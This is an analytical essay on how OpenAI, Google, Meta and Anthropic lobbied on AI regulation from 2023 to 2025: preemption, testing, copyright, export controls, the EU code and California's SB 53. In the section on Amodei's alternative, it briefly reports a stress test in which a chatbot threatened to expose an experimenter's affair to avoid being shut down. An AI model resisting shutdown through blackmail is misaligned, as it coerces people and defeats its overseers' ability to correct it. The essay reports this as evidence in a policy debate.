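The companies had already put their main requests in writing, in comments on the AI Action Plan that President Trump ordered in January 2025. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy invited comments until the middle of March. Meyer (2025) observed in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* that the biggest American companies all had strong views on the plan but did not all want the same things. They still agreed on a good deal. Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025) listed preemption of state laws, permissive copyright rules, balanced export controls and more infrastructure among the shared themes.

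OpenAI made the most elaborate proposal on preemption. OpenAI (2025), in a submission signed by Chris Lehane, its vice-president for global affairs, complained that state legislators had already introduced 781 AI bills that year. It proposed what Insurance Journal (2025) summed up as relief from state rules in exchange for voluntary access to models. The Commerce Department would run a single "front door" to the federal government, perhaps by "reimagining" the AI Safety Institute. Companies could use it to share what they knew about their models' risks and abilities, and government experts could test the models on secure federal premises.

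A company that took part would get a lot in return:

- protection from liability, including preemption of state rules on the security of frontier models, with SB 1047 as the example;
- classified intelligence about threats, such as foreign spying on AI companies;
- an easier path to government contracts, including national security work;
- strong protection for any information it shared.

OpenAI was less specific about what the government would get in return. It described participation as "purely voluntary and optional", and did not say how much access a company would have to give, how long before a release, or what would happen if the tests went badly. Nothing in the proposal would let the government stop a release, whereas under the 2023 plan an agency could have withdrawn OpenAI's licence.

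The offer still had some value. OpenAI proposed the protections for "participating companies", so a developer that did not take part might have remained subject to state law. That would have given companies a reason to let the government look at their models, which existing American law did not. The weakness is that companies would have received a legal right in return for whatever they chose to contribute. OpenAI also acknowledged in a footnote that preemption would require an act of Congress, so the White House could not have delivered the main part of the deal alone.

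Google also asked for preemption but offered nothing specific in exchange. In its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology Policy’s Request for Information* (2025), the company said that regulating frontier models was a matter for the federal government. It wanted a unified national framework that protected national security and let innovation thrive. A summary on Google's blog referred to a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules.

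Meta's priorities were different. According to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*, the company urged the government not to restrict open models, to use them in federal agencies wherever possible, and to settle the copyright question in developers' favour.

### Testing, disclosure and liability

Google and OpenAI both thought that government testers could contribute most on national security, where federal experts know things that companies don't, such as how people might misuse biological, chemical or nuclear knowledge. Google wanted the Commerce Department and NIST to create voluntary tests for the major risks, develop safety benchmarks and help a private testing industry grow. As in 2023, it preferred to rely on NIST's guidance and each industry's existing rules.

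Google's new idea was "home government" testing. A company whose model had abilities that mattered to national security would work with its own government on a narrow set of scientific tests. Other countries would accept the results and let the company sell there without further government evaluations. Google called this "test once, run everywhere". Because foreign governments would not test the model themselves, the plan depends on how good the home government's tests are and whether other countries trust them. For an American company, the home government was the United States, where testing was voluntary.

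The proposal went beyond pure self-regulation, because a developer that wanted to operate worldwide would have a strong reason to submit to such tests if other countries required them for market entry. But Google also wrote that governments should generally not impose "regulatory checkpoints" on the development of AI models. It was referring to foreign rules, though the principle would apply equally to a licence or an approval requirement in the United States.

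Google resisted disclosure rules more openly in 2025 than it had in 2023. It approved of the technical reports that companies already published about their models, but asked the US government to oppose any requirement to disclose trade secrets or details that would help someone bypass a model's safeguards. Those exceptions are reasonable, and California's SB 53 later allowed companies to redact such material. But Google also argued that overly broad disclosure rules harmed security and innovation and did the public little good. OpenAI did not discuss disclosure requirements in its submission. Altman had wanted companies to publish their test results in 2023, and in the 2025 hearing papers OpenAI described publishing as something it already did.

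OpenAI and Google also differed on liability, the question of who pays when a model causes harm. OpenAI wanted protection from liability as part of its bargain with the government. Google argued from the general principle that whoever controls a step in making or using an AI system should be responsible for that step. It said the original developer often cannot see how a customer uses its model and should not be responsible when customers or users misuse it. Google said developers should instead give customers enough documentation for them to meet their own legal duties.

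The principle works well when, for example, a hospital uses a general model for a medical task it was never meant for. It works less well for the dangers that worried senators in 2023. If a model helps someone make a biological weapon, that person is to blame, but the developer decided what the model could do and how well its safeguards worked. *America crafts an AI action plan*, an account of the filings in the newsletter Platformer, interpreted Google's request as a worry that an AI company might someday be held liable for great harm done with its model.

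OpenAI and Google both discussed serious dangers, mainly cyberattacks, weapons and foreign spying. Neither mentioned human extinction, although Altman and Hassabis had both signed the 2023 statement about it. Google's tone changed most in its complaint that AI policy had for too long given "disproportionate attention to the risks".

### Copyright and export controls

The three companies agreed most closely on copyright. The American doctrine of fair use allows some uses of copyrighted work without permission, and authors and publishers were suing AI companies over whether it covers training a model. OpenAI argued that it does, because a model learns patterns from works instead of reproducing them. It also argued on national security grounds that Chinese developers would use whatever data they liked, so if American companies could not rely on fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over".

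Google defended fair use too, and warned that negotiating with every data owner would be slow and unpredictable. Meta went further. It wanted President Trump to declare by executive order that training on copyrighted data is fair use, Platformer reported. On copyright, then, these companies wanted the government to take their side in an ongoing legal dispute, not just to do less.

The companies disagreed about export controls. In its last days, the Biden administration had issued the "AI diffusion rule", which sorted countries into three tiers and limited how many advanced AI chips most of them could buy. OpenAI proposed keeping the tiers but changing which countries belonged in each. Countries that committed to democratic principles in their use of AI could join the top tier, where OpenAI wanted to remove limits on computing power. The middle tier would hold only countries with a record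 of letting controlled chips leak to China. China and its close partners would stay in the bottom tier, cut off from American systems, and OpenAI suggested extending the ban to more kinds of chip.

OpenAI was therefore asking for strict and fairly detailed regulation here, with limits that would fall mainly on Chinese companies. At the May hearing, Altman said he was glad the administration was rescinding the diffusion rule. He still thought some constraints were necessary, and he described the goal as "winning diffusion", the phrase OpenAI had used in March. But he did not mention keeping the three tiers.

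Google, which sells computing power to customers around the world, criticised the rule more sharply. It said the rule disproportionately burdened American cloud companies and might undermine the administration's economic goals. It supported controls aimed at the most serious risks and wanted more resources for the office that enforces them.

Meta was more concerned with models than chips. It argued that controls on open models would take America out of the AI race and let Chinese companies such as DeepSeek set the world's standard. Platformer pointed out that Meta did not mention researchers who had used its Llama model to build applications for the Chinese military. The omission matters because Meta could not control who used the weights.

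### Where Hassabis and Google diverged

Hassabis's own remarks in 2025 do not quite match Google's filing. Early in the year he called for an international research centre for the safe development of artificial general intelligence, modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. He also wanted a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency to watch for unsafe projects, and one like the United Nations through which many countries could decide how to use the technology. This plan was fuller than the one he had sketched in 2023.

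He also doubted that it would happen soon. At the SXSW festival in London in June, he said that rules would need international cooperation to be effective, because AI crosses every border, and that the state of world politics made such cooperation difficult. He wanted regulation that could adapt as the technology and its problems became clearer.

Hassabis and Google agreed that frontier models needed international standards and that rules should not be rigid, but they disagreed about who should apply the standards. Google wanted the United States and "aligned countries" to develop them, and each government to test its own companies. Hassabis wanted an international body able to monitor projects in any country, in principle including those of both American and Chinese laboratories.

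Hassabis's remarks and Google's filing conflict less than they might seem to, because he was describing an ideal while Google was advising one government about the next few months. In February he had also co-written a post on Google's blog arguing that democracies should lead the development of AI, which is similar in spirit to the filing. His remarks didn't commit Google to anything. They are good evidence that the head of its AI laboratory still wanted strong international oversight, but not a reliable guide to what the company was asking Washington to do.

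### The European code and Meta's refusal

In July 2025 the companies had to decide whether to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models. The European Commission had asked independent experts to write the code, and published it on 10 July. It explains how model makers can meet the legal duties that the AI Act places on them from 2 August 2025. Signing was voluntary, but a company that refused would have to show in some other way that it was meeting those duties, and could expect more questions from regulators.

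The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models that might pose risks on a very large scale. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. Developers of such models promise to write a safety framework, send regulators a report on each model, in many cases use outside evaluators, and report serious incidents. They do not need official approval to release a model. The code is somewhat stricter than a transparency rule but much less strict than the licensing scheme Altman proposed in 2023.

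OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed the code. The day after it was published, OpenAI said it intended to sign if the EU formally approved that version. At the same time, it urged Europe to put less effort into regulation and more into helping its innovators. Anthropic was the most positive. It said the code advanced transparency, safety and accountability, and asked mainly that the code stay flexible as the science of testing developed.

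Google had the strongest reservations of the three. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, wrote on 30 July that the Act and the code risked slowing the development of AI in Europe. He worried about departures from existing EU copyright law, steps that might delay approvals, and requirements that could expose trade secrets. Google had made the same complaint about trade secrets to the White House in March. It signed the code anyway, so its objection to broad disclosure was not absolute, at least when a law already required some of it.

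Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Joel Kaplan, Clegg's successor, announced the decision on LinkedIn on 18 July and wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". He said that the code created legal uncertainty for developers, went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", and would hold back frontier model development in Europe and European companies hoping to build on those models. He noted that more than 40 large European businesses had asked the Commission to delay parts of the Act.

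Kaplan's complaint that the code went beyond the law had some merit, since Google had a similar worry about copyright. But three competitors with comparable models judged that they could accept the same text. Kaplan had also called an earlier draft unworkable in February, so the final wording was probably not the only reason for Meta's objection. Another may be that Meta releases its models' weights. The safety chapter calls for developers to track risks after release, which is much harder once the weights have been given away. But Kaplan did not make that argument in his July post.

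Meta remained subject to the Act after refusing the code. The decision shows that Meta would not make promises beyond its legal duties, even ones its main rivals had made. In 2023 it had signed the White House commitments alongside those rivals.

### Zuckerberg's caution about open release

On 30 July, twelve days after Kaplan's announcement, Zuckerberg published a short memo called *Personal Superintelligence*. He wrote that superintelligence was now in sight and that Meta wanted to give it to individuals to use for their own goals. He added that it would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

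A year earlier, Zuckerberg had argued in his essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* that open release was necessary for a good future with AI. The memo was more guarded, though he had never promised to release everything. In a 2024 interview, he had said that Meta would hold back a model if some change in its abilities made release irresponsible. On the day of the memo, he told investors that his thinking had not particularly changed. He also gave them another reason for holding models back: some had become so large that few outsiders could run them, and releasing those might mainly help competitors.

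Meta moved closer to Amodei's 2023 position on one point when Zuckerberg publicly agreed in the memo that some future models might be too dangerous to publish. He did not agree that a government should have any part in that decision. He asked for no rules in the memo, and four months earlier Meta had urged the White House not to restrict open models.

### The positions in 2025

The table below has the same format as the 2023 table, and a dash means the same thing. The first column now records the European code instead of the White House commitments. The two aren't exactly comparable, because the code is voluntary to sign but tied to a binding law. Anthropic's row also reflects its support for SB 53 and its request that the government build up its capacity to test models for national security risks.

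| Company | Voluntary commitments | Transparency rule | Third-party testing | Pre-release approval | Licensing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signed the EU code; reaffirmed the Seoul commitments | – | Voluntary, by government and outside experts | Opposed | – |
| Anthropic | Signed the EU code | Duty to publish safety plans and report incidents | Yes, with more government capacity | – | – |
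| Google DeepMind and Google | Signed the EU code, with reservations | Opposed broad disclosure duties | Voluntary government tests, accepted abroad; Hassabis: an international monitor | Opposed "regulatory checkpoints" on model development | – |
| Meta | Refused to sign the EU code | – | – | – | – |

OpenAI's row changed most. Altman no longer asked for either form of government permission in the last two columns, and he opposed one outright. Voluntary testing replaced independent audits, and the call to publish test results disappeared. Google's entries for transparency and pre-release approval changed from a dash to opposition, while its interest in testing became more specific. Meta changed only in the first column, from signing to refusing. Anthropic dropped its demand that models pass tests before release and asked for a broader duty of disclosure than in 2023.

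## How Anthropic's position differed in 2025

Anthropic had already begun to back away from calling for tests that models must pass before 2025. In October 2024, about a month after Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and shortly before the presidential election, the company published *The case for targeted regulation*, which set out the rules it wanted. It saw more urgency than it had in 2023 but asked for less regulation.

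### The eighteen-month warning

Anthropic urged governments to act within eighteen months, by about April 2026, because it thought the chance to prevent risks was disappearing. It pointed to how fast models were improving. In October 2023, its Claude 2 model solved about 2% of the problems in a test drawn from real programming work, and a year later Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 49%. On the hardest part of a test of graduate-level science, scores rose from about 39% to 77% in ten months, close to human experts' 81%.

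These tests measure general ability, so they are only indirect evidence of danger. Anthropic conceded that frontier models still gave someone seeking biological, chemical or nuclear weapons relatively little help beyond what existing software and the internet provided. It argued for acting soon because that help was growing quickly and preparations had to be made first.

The proposal grew out of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan it had adopted in September 2023. The policy has an "if-then" structure. Anthropic tests its models regularly, and if one crosses a set capability threshold, the company has to apply stronger safeguards. Anthropic called such plans a prototype for regulation and wanted a law with three elements:

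1. Companies would have to publish a plan of this kind, along with risk evaluations for each new generation of models, and there would be some way to verify what they published.
2. The government would push companies towards good plans, for example by setting standards that a plan must meet.
3. The rules would be simple and narrow.

The second element was included because a company subject only to a transparency rule "could simply declare very weak safety and security practices". The third marked a change of tone from 2023, when Amodei told senators that a substantial slowdown in AI development might be necessary. Anthropic now wanted to greatly reduce catastrophic risk for a "small and manageable" compliance cost, and it did not propose that any government body approve models before release.

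Anthropic still disagreed with Google about regulating AI by use, for much the same reason Hirono had given in 2023. It preferred that Congress regulate AI but doubted that Congress would act fast enough. It thought that state laws could serve as a backstop and that a later federal law could preempt them.

### The March 2025 submission

Anthropic sent its advice on the AI Action Plan to the White House on 6 March 2025. It expected "powerful AI", meaning systems at least as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, as soon as late 2026 or 2027. Its first request was that the government get better at testing models for national security risks. Anthropic (2025) wanted the administration to keep the AI Safety Institute, have NIST develop security tests with the companies, and provide the classified computers and expert staff to run them. Meyer noted that mass firings had hit both NIST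 and the institute hard.

Anthropic gave two examples of why this mattered. Its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had become better at helping with parts of biological weapons development, which the company called concerning. DeepSeek's R1 had answered most of Anthropic's questions about making biological weapons, even when the malicious intent was obvious. Anthropic did not think R1 was capable enough to be a direct threat, but a later model with equally weak safeguards might be.

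In one sentence of its submission, Anthropic went further than anything OpenAI or Google proposed. It wrote that if there was evidence that AI systems posed critical national security risks, developers "should be required to test their systems for these risks". This was still much weaker than Amodei's request in 2023. The requirement would apply only once there was such evidence, and Anthropic did not say that a model had to pass the tests. It also did not say how much evidence would be enough, although it had just described some from its own product.

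Anthropic also addressed a narrower range of risks. In 2023 Amodei had suggested that tests might eventually go well beyond national security. A reader on the forum LessWrong complained that the submission overlooked accidental harm, where nobody is trying to misuse the AI. The complaint is mostly fair. The submission came closest to addressing such harm when it requested a study of the security needed to keep control of "highly agentic" models, which can carry out long tasks on their own.

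Anthropic wanted stricter export controls than OpenAI or Google did. It wanted to stop sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the existing controls. It also wanted to require countries at high risk of smuggling to sign agreements with the United States before hosting data centres with more than 50,000 American chips. Most countries could then order up to 1,700 advanced chips, worth about $40 million, without a licence, and Anthropic wanted to lower that limit.

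Anthropic's proposals on energy and government use of AI were much like its competitors'. It proposed building 50 gigawatts of new power capacity for the AI industry by 2027, with faster permits for power lines and data centres. It also wanted the government to find every task in which federal employees handle text, images, audio or video, and add AI to each one.

Anthropic didn't ask for preemption, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. But TechNet, a trade group whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, suggested a moratorium on state laws about frontier models until national standards existed. Anthropic's membership is weak evidence of its own view, especially since the company spent part of that summer opposing a moratorium.

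### The missing commitments

On the day Anthropic filed its submission, People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reported that the company had deleted its 2023 White House commitments from its website. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, had noticed the change on the page where Anthropic tracked its voluntary commitments. The deleted commitments included sharing information about managing AI risks and researching bias and discrimination. A separate set of commitments about sexual abuse images remained on the page.

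Jack Clark told the group that the removal "isn't a change in substance" and that Anthropic still followed the commitments. He said the removal had caused confusion and the company was working on a fix.

An archived copy of Anthropic's commitments page lists the 2023 promises. The page is dated November 2024 but describes a research project that Anthropic launched in February 2025, so someone must have edited it after the launch. The copy could show the page just before the deletion or after Anthropic restored the promises. Either way, the episode is poor evidence of a change in policy. Clark had reaffirmed the commitments by name, which OpenAI did not do when Schatz asked about them two months later.

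### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's budget bill with a clause to stop states and local governments from enforcing laws on AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years. The clause covered both existing and new laws, and defined AI broadly enough to include facial recognition and tools used in hiring and housing, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision*. It made narrow exceptions, for example for laws that apply generally and measures that promote innovation. It set no federal rules to replace the state laws.

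Senate rules allow only budget matters in this kind of bill, so the Senate turned the ban into a condition of federal funding. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025) explains that under the text of 5 June, states that regulated AI would lose federal broadband subsidies. A state could in principle keep its AI laws by giving up the subsidies, but the programme was worth $42 billion nationally.

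The AI moratorium drew opposition from both parties, including 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. A last attempt at compromise would have shortened the moratorium to five years and exempted some state laws, but it collapsed during an all-night session of votes on amendments. On 1 July, senators removed the whole provision by 99 votes to 1. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against removal, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy.

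Meta had pushed hard for the moratorium, which Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) called a top priority for Meta and Microsoft. Google's support was less visible, but PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Seek 10-Year Freeze on State AI Rules*, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that lobbyists for Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft were urging the Senate to adopt it. The four companies lobbied through the trade body Incompas, and none would comment, according to AppleInsider.

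OpenAI wanted preemption, but there is less evidence that it wanted the moratorium in particular. Its March proposal offered relief from state law only to companies that took part in its scheme, whereas the moratorium would have suspended those laws for everyone without requiring anything in return.

Anthropic lobbied against the moratorium in 2025. It opposed suspending state laws with nothing to replace them, but it had accepted in 2024 that a federal law might preempt state ones. The Future of Life Institute is therefore too broad in recording this lobbying as opposition to federal preemption.

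### Amodei's alternative

Amodei argued against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in *The New York Times* on 5 June, the day the Senate's version came out. He called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument", Quartz reported, because AI might fundamentally change the world within two years. Without a federal plan, he argued, the country would have neither state action nor a national policy. He asked Congress and the White House to write a federal transparency standard instead.

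Part of his evidence came from an Anthropic stress test in which the company's chatbot threatened to reveal an experimenter's affair unless the experimenter dropped a plan to shut it down. He also cited reports that a version of Google's Gemini was close to being able to help with cyberattacks. He concluded that it was no longer enough for companies to test their models and publish the results voluntarily. He thought states should be free to pass their own disclosure laws until there was a federal standard, provided these laws were not too prescriptive.

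Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* reported objections from two critics at free-market think tanks. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Cato Institute called the stress test "very contrived". He also thought 50 state transparency laws would be burdensome and might make models harder to understand. But he supported a national transparency rule, so he and Amodei disagreed mainly about what to do until Congress passed one.

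Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute argued that Amodei had misdescribed the choice. The leading state proposals, he said, included audits, liability and even criminal penalties, so the real alternatives were a light federal disclosure rule and much more intrusive state laws. Chilson meant this as a reason to distrust the states, but it also complicates the view of Amodei as the defender of strict regulation. A federal transparency rule that preempted state laws might have eliminated the state audit requirements that most resembled what Amodei wanted in 2023.

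Anthropic took the same position after the administration published its Action Plan in July. It praised the plan's support for CAISI and for research on controlling AI systems, and said it shared the administration's concern about a patchwork of prescriptive laws. Anthropic wanted the plan to do more on transparency. It also criticised the administration's decision to allow H20 sales to China, and still opposed blocking state laws if the federal government failed to act.

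### SB 53 and the four companies

California's SB 53, which required large AI companies to publish safety plans and report incidents, was close to what Anthropic had asked for. Amodei (2025) wrote in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that the company still preferred a federal standard but had supported the bill because AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress. He added that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the bill's exemption for companies with revenue below $500 million. He wrote the statement after David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, accused the company of regulatory capture.

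The law is much weaker than licensing because California does not approve models before release, and may first see a summary of the risk assessment on the day the model comes out. Even after release, it would be hard to penalise a developer that wrote an undemanding framework and followed it. Anthropic had identified this weakness in transparency rules in 2024 and suggested a minimum standard for frameworks, but the law does not include one.

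The law also required little that Anthropic was not already doing, since the company had had a public safety policy since 2023. In December 2025 it issued a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53 and other legal requirements. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage and loss of control by AI, and harmful manipulation. Anthropic says the older Responsible Scaling Policy is still voluntary and may go beyond the law or differ from it. Promises that appear only in the older policy therefore remain voluntary, even though the compliance framework is legally binding.

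The other three companies were less supportive of the bill. While it was before the legislature, OpenAI, Meta and Google were pressing the White House and Congress to block state AI rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025). That campaign is the best evidence of Google's attitude to the bill. OpenAI also wrote to Newsom in August and, without naming SB 53, asked California to treat developers as meeting state requirements if they had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. After Newsom signed the bill, OpenAI welcomed it as a step towards harmonisation with federal rules, and a Meta spokesperson called it a positive step towards balanced regulation.

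OpenAI and Google lobbied against the law, but they seem to have objected mostly to states making the rules, not to the law's contents. They had just signed the European code, which is in some ways stricter. Meta, which also lobbied against the law, had refused to sign the code, so its resistance went further.

### Exception or retreat

Unlike its competitors, Anthropic campaigned in 2025 for a new, legally binding rule on frontier models, while OpenAI offered voluntary cooperation and Google resisted broad disclosure duties. It opposed a moratorium that Meta and Google's lobbyists wanted, and supported a state law while both companies were trying to stop states from legislating. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big for New York Influence in AI Regulation War* (2025) reports that Anthropic first registered to lobby in New York in July, the month after the state's legislature passed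 its own AI safety bill, the RAISE Act. Anthropic also supported that bill.

Anthropic clearly asked for less regulation in 2025 than Amodei had in his July 2023 testimony, when he wanted models that failed safety tests kept off the market. By October 2024 Anthropic was asking for companies to publish plans, with some pressure to make the plans good and some way to verify them. The law it endorsed in 2025 required companies to publish plans and follow them, but did not require outside checks or set a minimum standard. Anthropic still wanted government experts to test models, but no longer asked for the results to determine whether a company could release a model.

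Amodei explained the choice in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026, when he was calling for binding tests again. He gave two reasons, which don't fit together perfectly. The first was political: most policymakers still saw AI as an ordinary technology, so measures such as transparency laws and export controls were "not enough, but they have felt like all that was possible". The second concerned how to design good rules. Anthropic had known that AI might one day escape human control or help people make biological weapons, but not exactly how the risks would appear or how best to test for them. A law written too early might impose pointless duties and miss the real dangers. On this second account, transparency was the right policy for the time, because it would produce the evidence for better laws later.

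What the company wrote at the time supports both reasons, so Amodei did not invent the explanation afterwards. In October 2024 it said it was "pragmatically interested" in a proposal that enough people could get behind, and that any rules had to be flexible. The March 2025 submission followed the sequence he later described, in which the government would first learn to test models and then decide whether to require testing.

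Amodei told senators in 2023 that the science of testing was in its infancy, but he asked for compulsory tests anyway. His uncertainty about the risks therefore can't by itself explain why he later asked for less. By then, Anthropic also had experience with its own safety policy. Amodei wrote that a rigid list of requirements could easily lead a company to devote 95% of its compliance effort to things that turned out to matter very little, while missing some of the biggest risks. He said Anthropic had seen this problem several times, and that a company can revise its own policy much more easily than a legislature can revise a law.

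That is a reasonable argument for flexible rules and for delaying detailed ones, but a weaker argument for giving up on outside verification, which Anthropic had wanted in 2024. Lawmakers who base later rules on companies' disclosures need to know that those disclosures are accurate and don't omit bad results.

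## The view that little really changed

Some defenders and some critics of the companies doubt that the leaders' positions changed much. A defender can say that the leaders always wanted strict rules only for future models, and that they still backed testing in 2025. A critic can say that the companies had fought binding rules since before ChatGPT, and that in 2025 their leaders began saying in public what their lobbyists had long said in private.

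### A request with conditions

Altman never proposed a licence for ChatGPT. In writing, he confined licensing or registration to models above a "crucial threshold of capabilities". His spoken opening statement, in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*, was slightly more tentative, saying that the government "might consider" licensing and testing for such models. The abilities he named at the hearing were self-copying, help with new biological agents, and persuasion. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) took the mention of self-copying as a hint of "futuristic concerns". Two years later, Cruz asked about prior approval without mentioning a threshold. A defender of this view can therefore read Altman's "disastrous" as a rejection of government approval for AI products in general, which he had never requested.

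Altman also supported outside testing in both years. In 2023 he wrote that independent experts should check OpenAI's approach to safety. He cited the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that had tested GPT-4 before its release to see whether it could carry out certain actions on its own. In 2025 he still said outside testers were critically important. Google and Anthropic wanted the government to do more testing.

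OpenAI's proposals in 2023 and 2025 also both included incentives for companies. Altman's written proposal in 2023 paired licensing or registration with "incentives for full compliance". In March 2025, OpenAI proposed protection from state law for companies that cooperated with federal testers, but by then it had dropped the licensing or registration requirement.

### What OpenAI asked for in Europe

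Critics mainly cite the companies' lobbying over the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission first proposed in 2021. The draft sorted AI systems by use and put strict duties on "high-risk" ones, such as systems for screening job applicants. General-purpose models were hard to classify because people can use them for almost anything. Lawmakers had to decide whether to treat the models themselves as high-risk, which would have made their developers responsible for transparency, traceability and human oversight.

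Five weeks after Altman's Senate appearance, Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, published documents in TIME that the magazine had obtained from the Commission. The most important was a seven-page white paper from September 2022, about two months before ChatGPT came out. In it, OpenAI wrote that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was "not a high-risk system" by itself. It made four main requests:

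1. **A secure exemption for general-purpose systems.** The draft exempted a provider that ruled out high-risk uses in its instructions, but withdrew the exemption if the provider had reason to expect misuse. OpenAI wanted providers to keep it if they regularly assessed the risk of misuse and took reasonable steps against it.
2. **No special clause for generated text and images.** One amendment would have made a system high-risk if it produced text that could pass for a person's. OpenAI preferred to rely on the Act's labelling rules.
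3. **Faster safety updates.** A company would not need a new official assessment each time it changed a system to make it safer, but would have to undo a change that turned out to do harm.
4. **Narrower rules for schools and employers.** OpenAI accepted that a system that decides whom to hire should be high-risk, but not one that helps someone draft a job advertisement or an exam question.

OpenAI sensibly pointed out that a provider that loses its exemption when it learns of misuse has a reason not to look for it. But under OpenAI's alternative, the company would have judged its own precautions. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now summed up OpenAI's message for TIME as "trust us to self-regulate".

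OpenAI got much of what it wanted. Perrigo calls the version that the European Parliament approved on 14 June 2023 the final text, but it was Parliament's position for further negotiations. It did not class general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk, and it dropped the clause on human-like text. It would instead have required developers of "foundation models", roughly the large general-purpose models, to prevent illegal content, disclose their use of copyrighted training data and assess risks. OpenAI told TIME that it had supported the new category and had written the white paper at the request of EU policymakers.

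It is harder to say how much OpenAI's lobbying contributed, because larger companies and the American government made similar arguments. The Biden administration warned the EU in October 2022 that risk-management duties for every provider of general-purpose AI would be "very burdensome" and sometimes impossible, according to Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022).

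Altman then criticised the draft law in public. At a London event in May 2023, about a week after he had asked senators for a licensing agency, he said of the EU's requirements, "If we can comply, we will, and if we can't, we'll cease operating." ITPro's *Sam Altman reverses threat to ‘leave Europe’ over AI regulations* reports that he also spoke of "technical limits to what's possible". According to The Decoder (2023), he told Reuters that the draft risked over-regulation and suggested that he wanted a different definition of a general-purpose system. Within days he said that OpenAI had no plans to leave Europe.

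Altman's request to the Senate for a strict rule on models that did not exist yet does not contradict OpenAI's lobbying for light rules on the models it was selling. But the lobbying does show how much the threshold mattered to the company, and that OpenAI was less forthcoming in private. A Commission source told Perrigo that when OpenAI's staff first met officials in June 2022, they raised worries about the high-risk label but "did not tell us what good regulation should look like".

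### Google and Meta in Brussels

*Big Tech Is Already Lobbying to Water Down Europe's AI Rules* (Perrigo, 2023) reported that Google had argued in the summer of 2022 that general-purpose systems "are not themselves high-risk" because they have no specific purpose. Google wanted the duties to fall on whoever put a model to a risky use. More than 50 institutions and experts signed a letter against exempting such models. Supporters of regulating them argued that only the developers know how they trained a model, and only they can change it. This argument is especially strong for the dangers Altman named, because a small firm that builds an app on someone else's model can hardly find out whether the model would help make a biological weapon.

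In October 2023 the negotiators considered a proposal closer to what Altman had recommended to Congress. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) describes a top tier for "very capable foundation models", whose abilities went beyond the state of the art and might not yet be fully understood. Independent auditors would have vetted these models regularly, and developers would have needed a strong plan for reducing risks. By one estimate the tier would have covered about ten providers, including OpenAI, Google and Meta.

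Google asked the negotiators to reject the tier. It compared the approach to regulating the details of how a factory builds a car instead of crash-testing the car. The comparison is odd because an outside examination of a very capable model is much more like a crash test than a factory inspection. That same month, Hassabis told the *Guardian* that an international body might one day audit AI systems.

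Meta sent governments a 134-page table comparing the three EU institutions' versions of the AI Act. In the fourth column, meant for the negotiators' agreed text, Meta put its own wording for dozens of provisions. It opposed disclosure of copyrighted training data, saying that the Act was "not the right place to regulate copyright", and objected to reporting on environmental impact. The Future of Life Institute adds that Meta sought exemptions for open-source systems, but its sources for this are an open letter and a later news report.

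Corporate Europe Observatory is a campaign group that wants lawmakers to treat large technology companies like tobacco companies, so the documents it obtained are better evidence than its conclusions. It also counted 97 meetings about AI between senior Commission officials and outsiders in 2023, of which 84 were with industry and 12 with civil society groups. The count measures access and doesn't cover what each group asked for.

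Some critics overstate the case. Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* claims that the companies privately resisted "any form of regulation of foundation models". But OpenAI supported a separate category with some duties, and in September 2023 Google accepted rules for the most capable models in high-risk uses. The companies also didn't get everything they wanted. *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* (Smith, Stanley and colleagues, 2024) describes legal duties specific to general-purpose models and a separate class for the most capable. OpenAI now publishes summaries of its training data because the AI Act requires it to. Google had wanted to remove a similar duty, to disclose copyrighted training material.

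### Whether the companies kept their 2023 promises

If the companies had been insincere in 2023, they might also have ignored the White House commitments, which nobody could enforce. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked how well all 16 companies that had signed by July 2024 kept their commitments. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders test its model. Two researchers independently scored every company, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, and the whole team settled disagreements.

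The average score was 53.3%, and Apple scored lowest, at 13.3%. The four companies relevant here all scored above average. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the indicators in the last two columns.

| Company | Score | Indicators met, out of 30 | Agreement giving US government testers access | Tests covering every risk area in the commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% | 25 | Yes | Yes |
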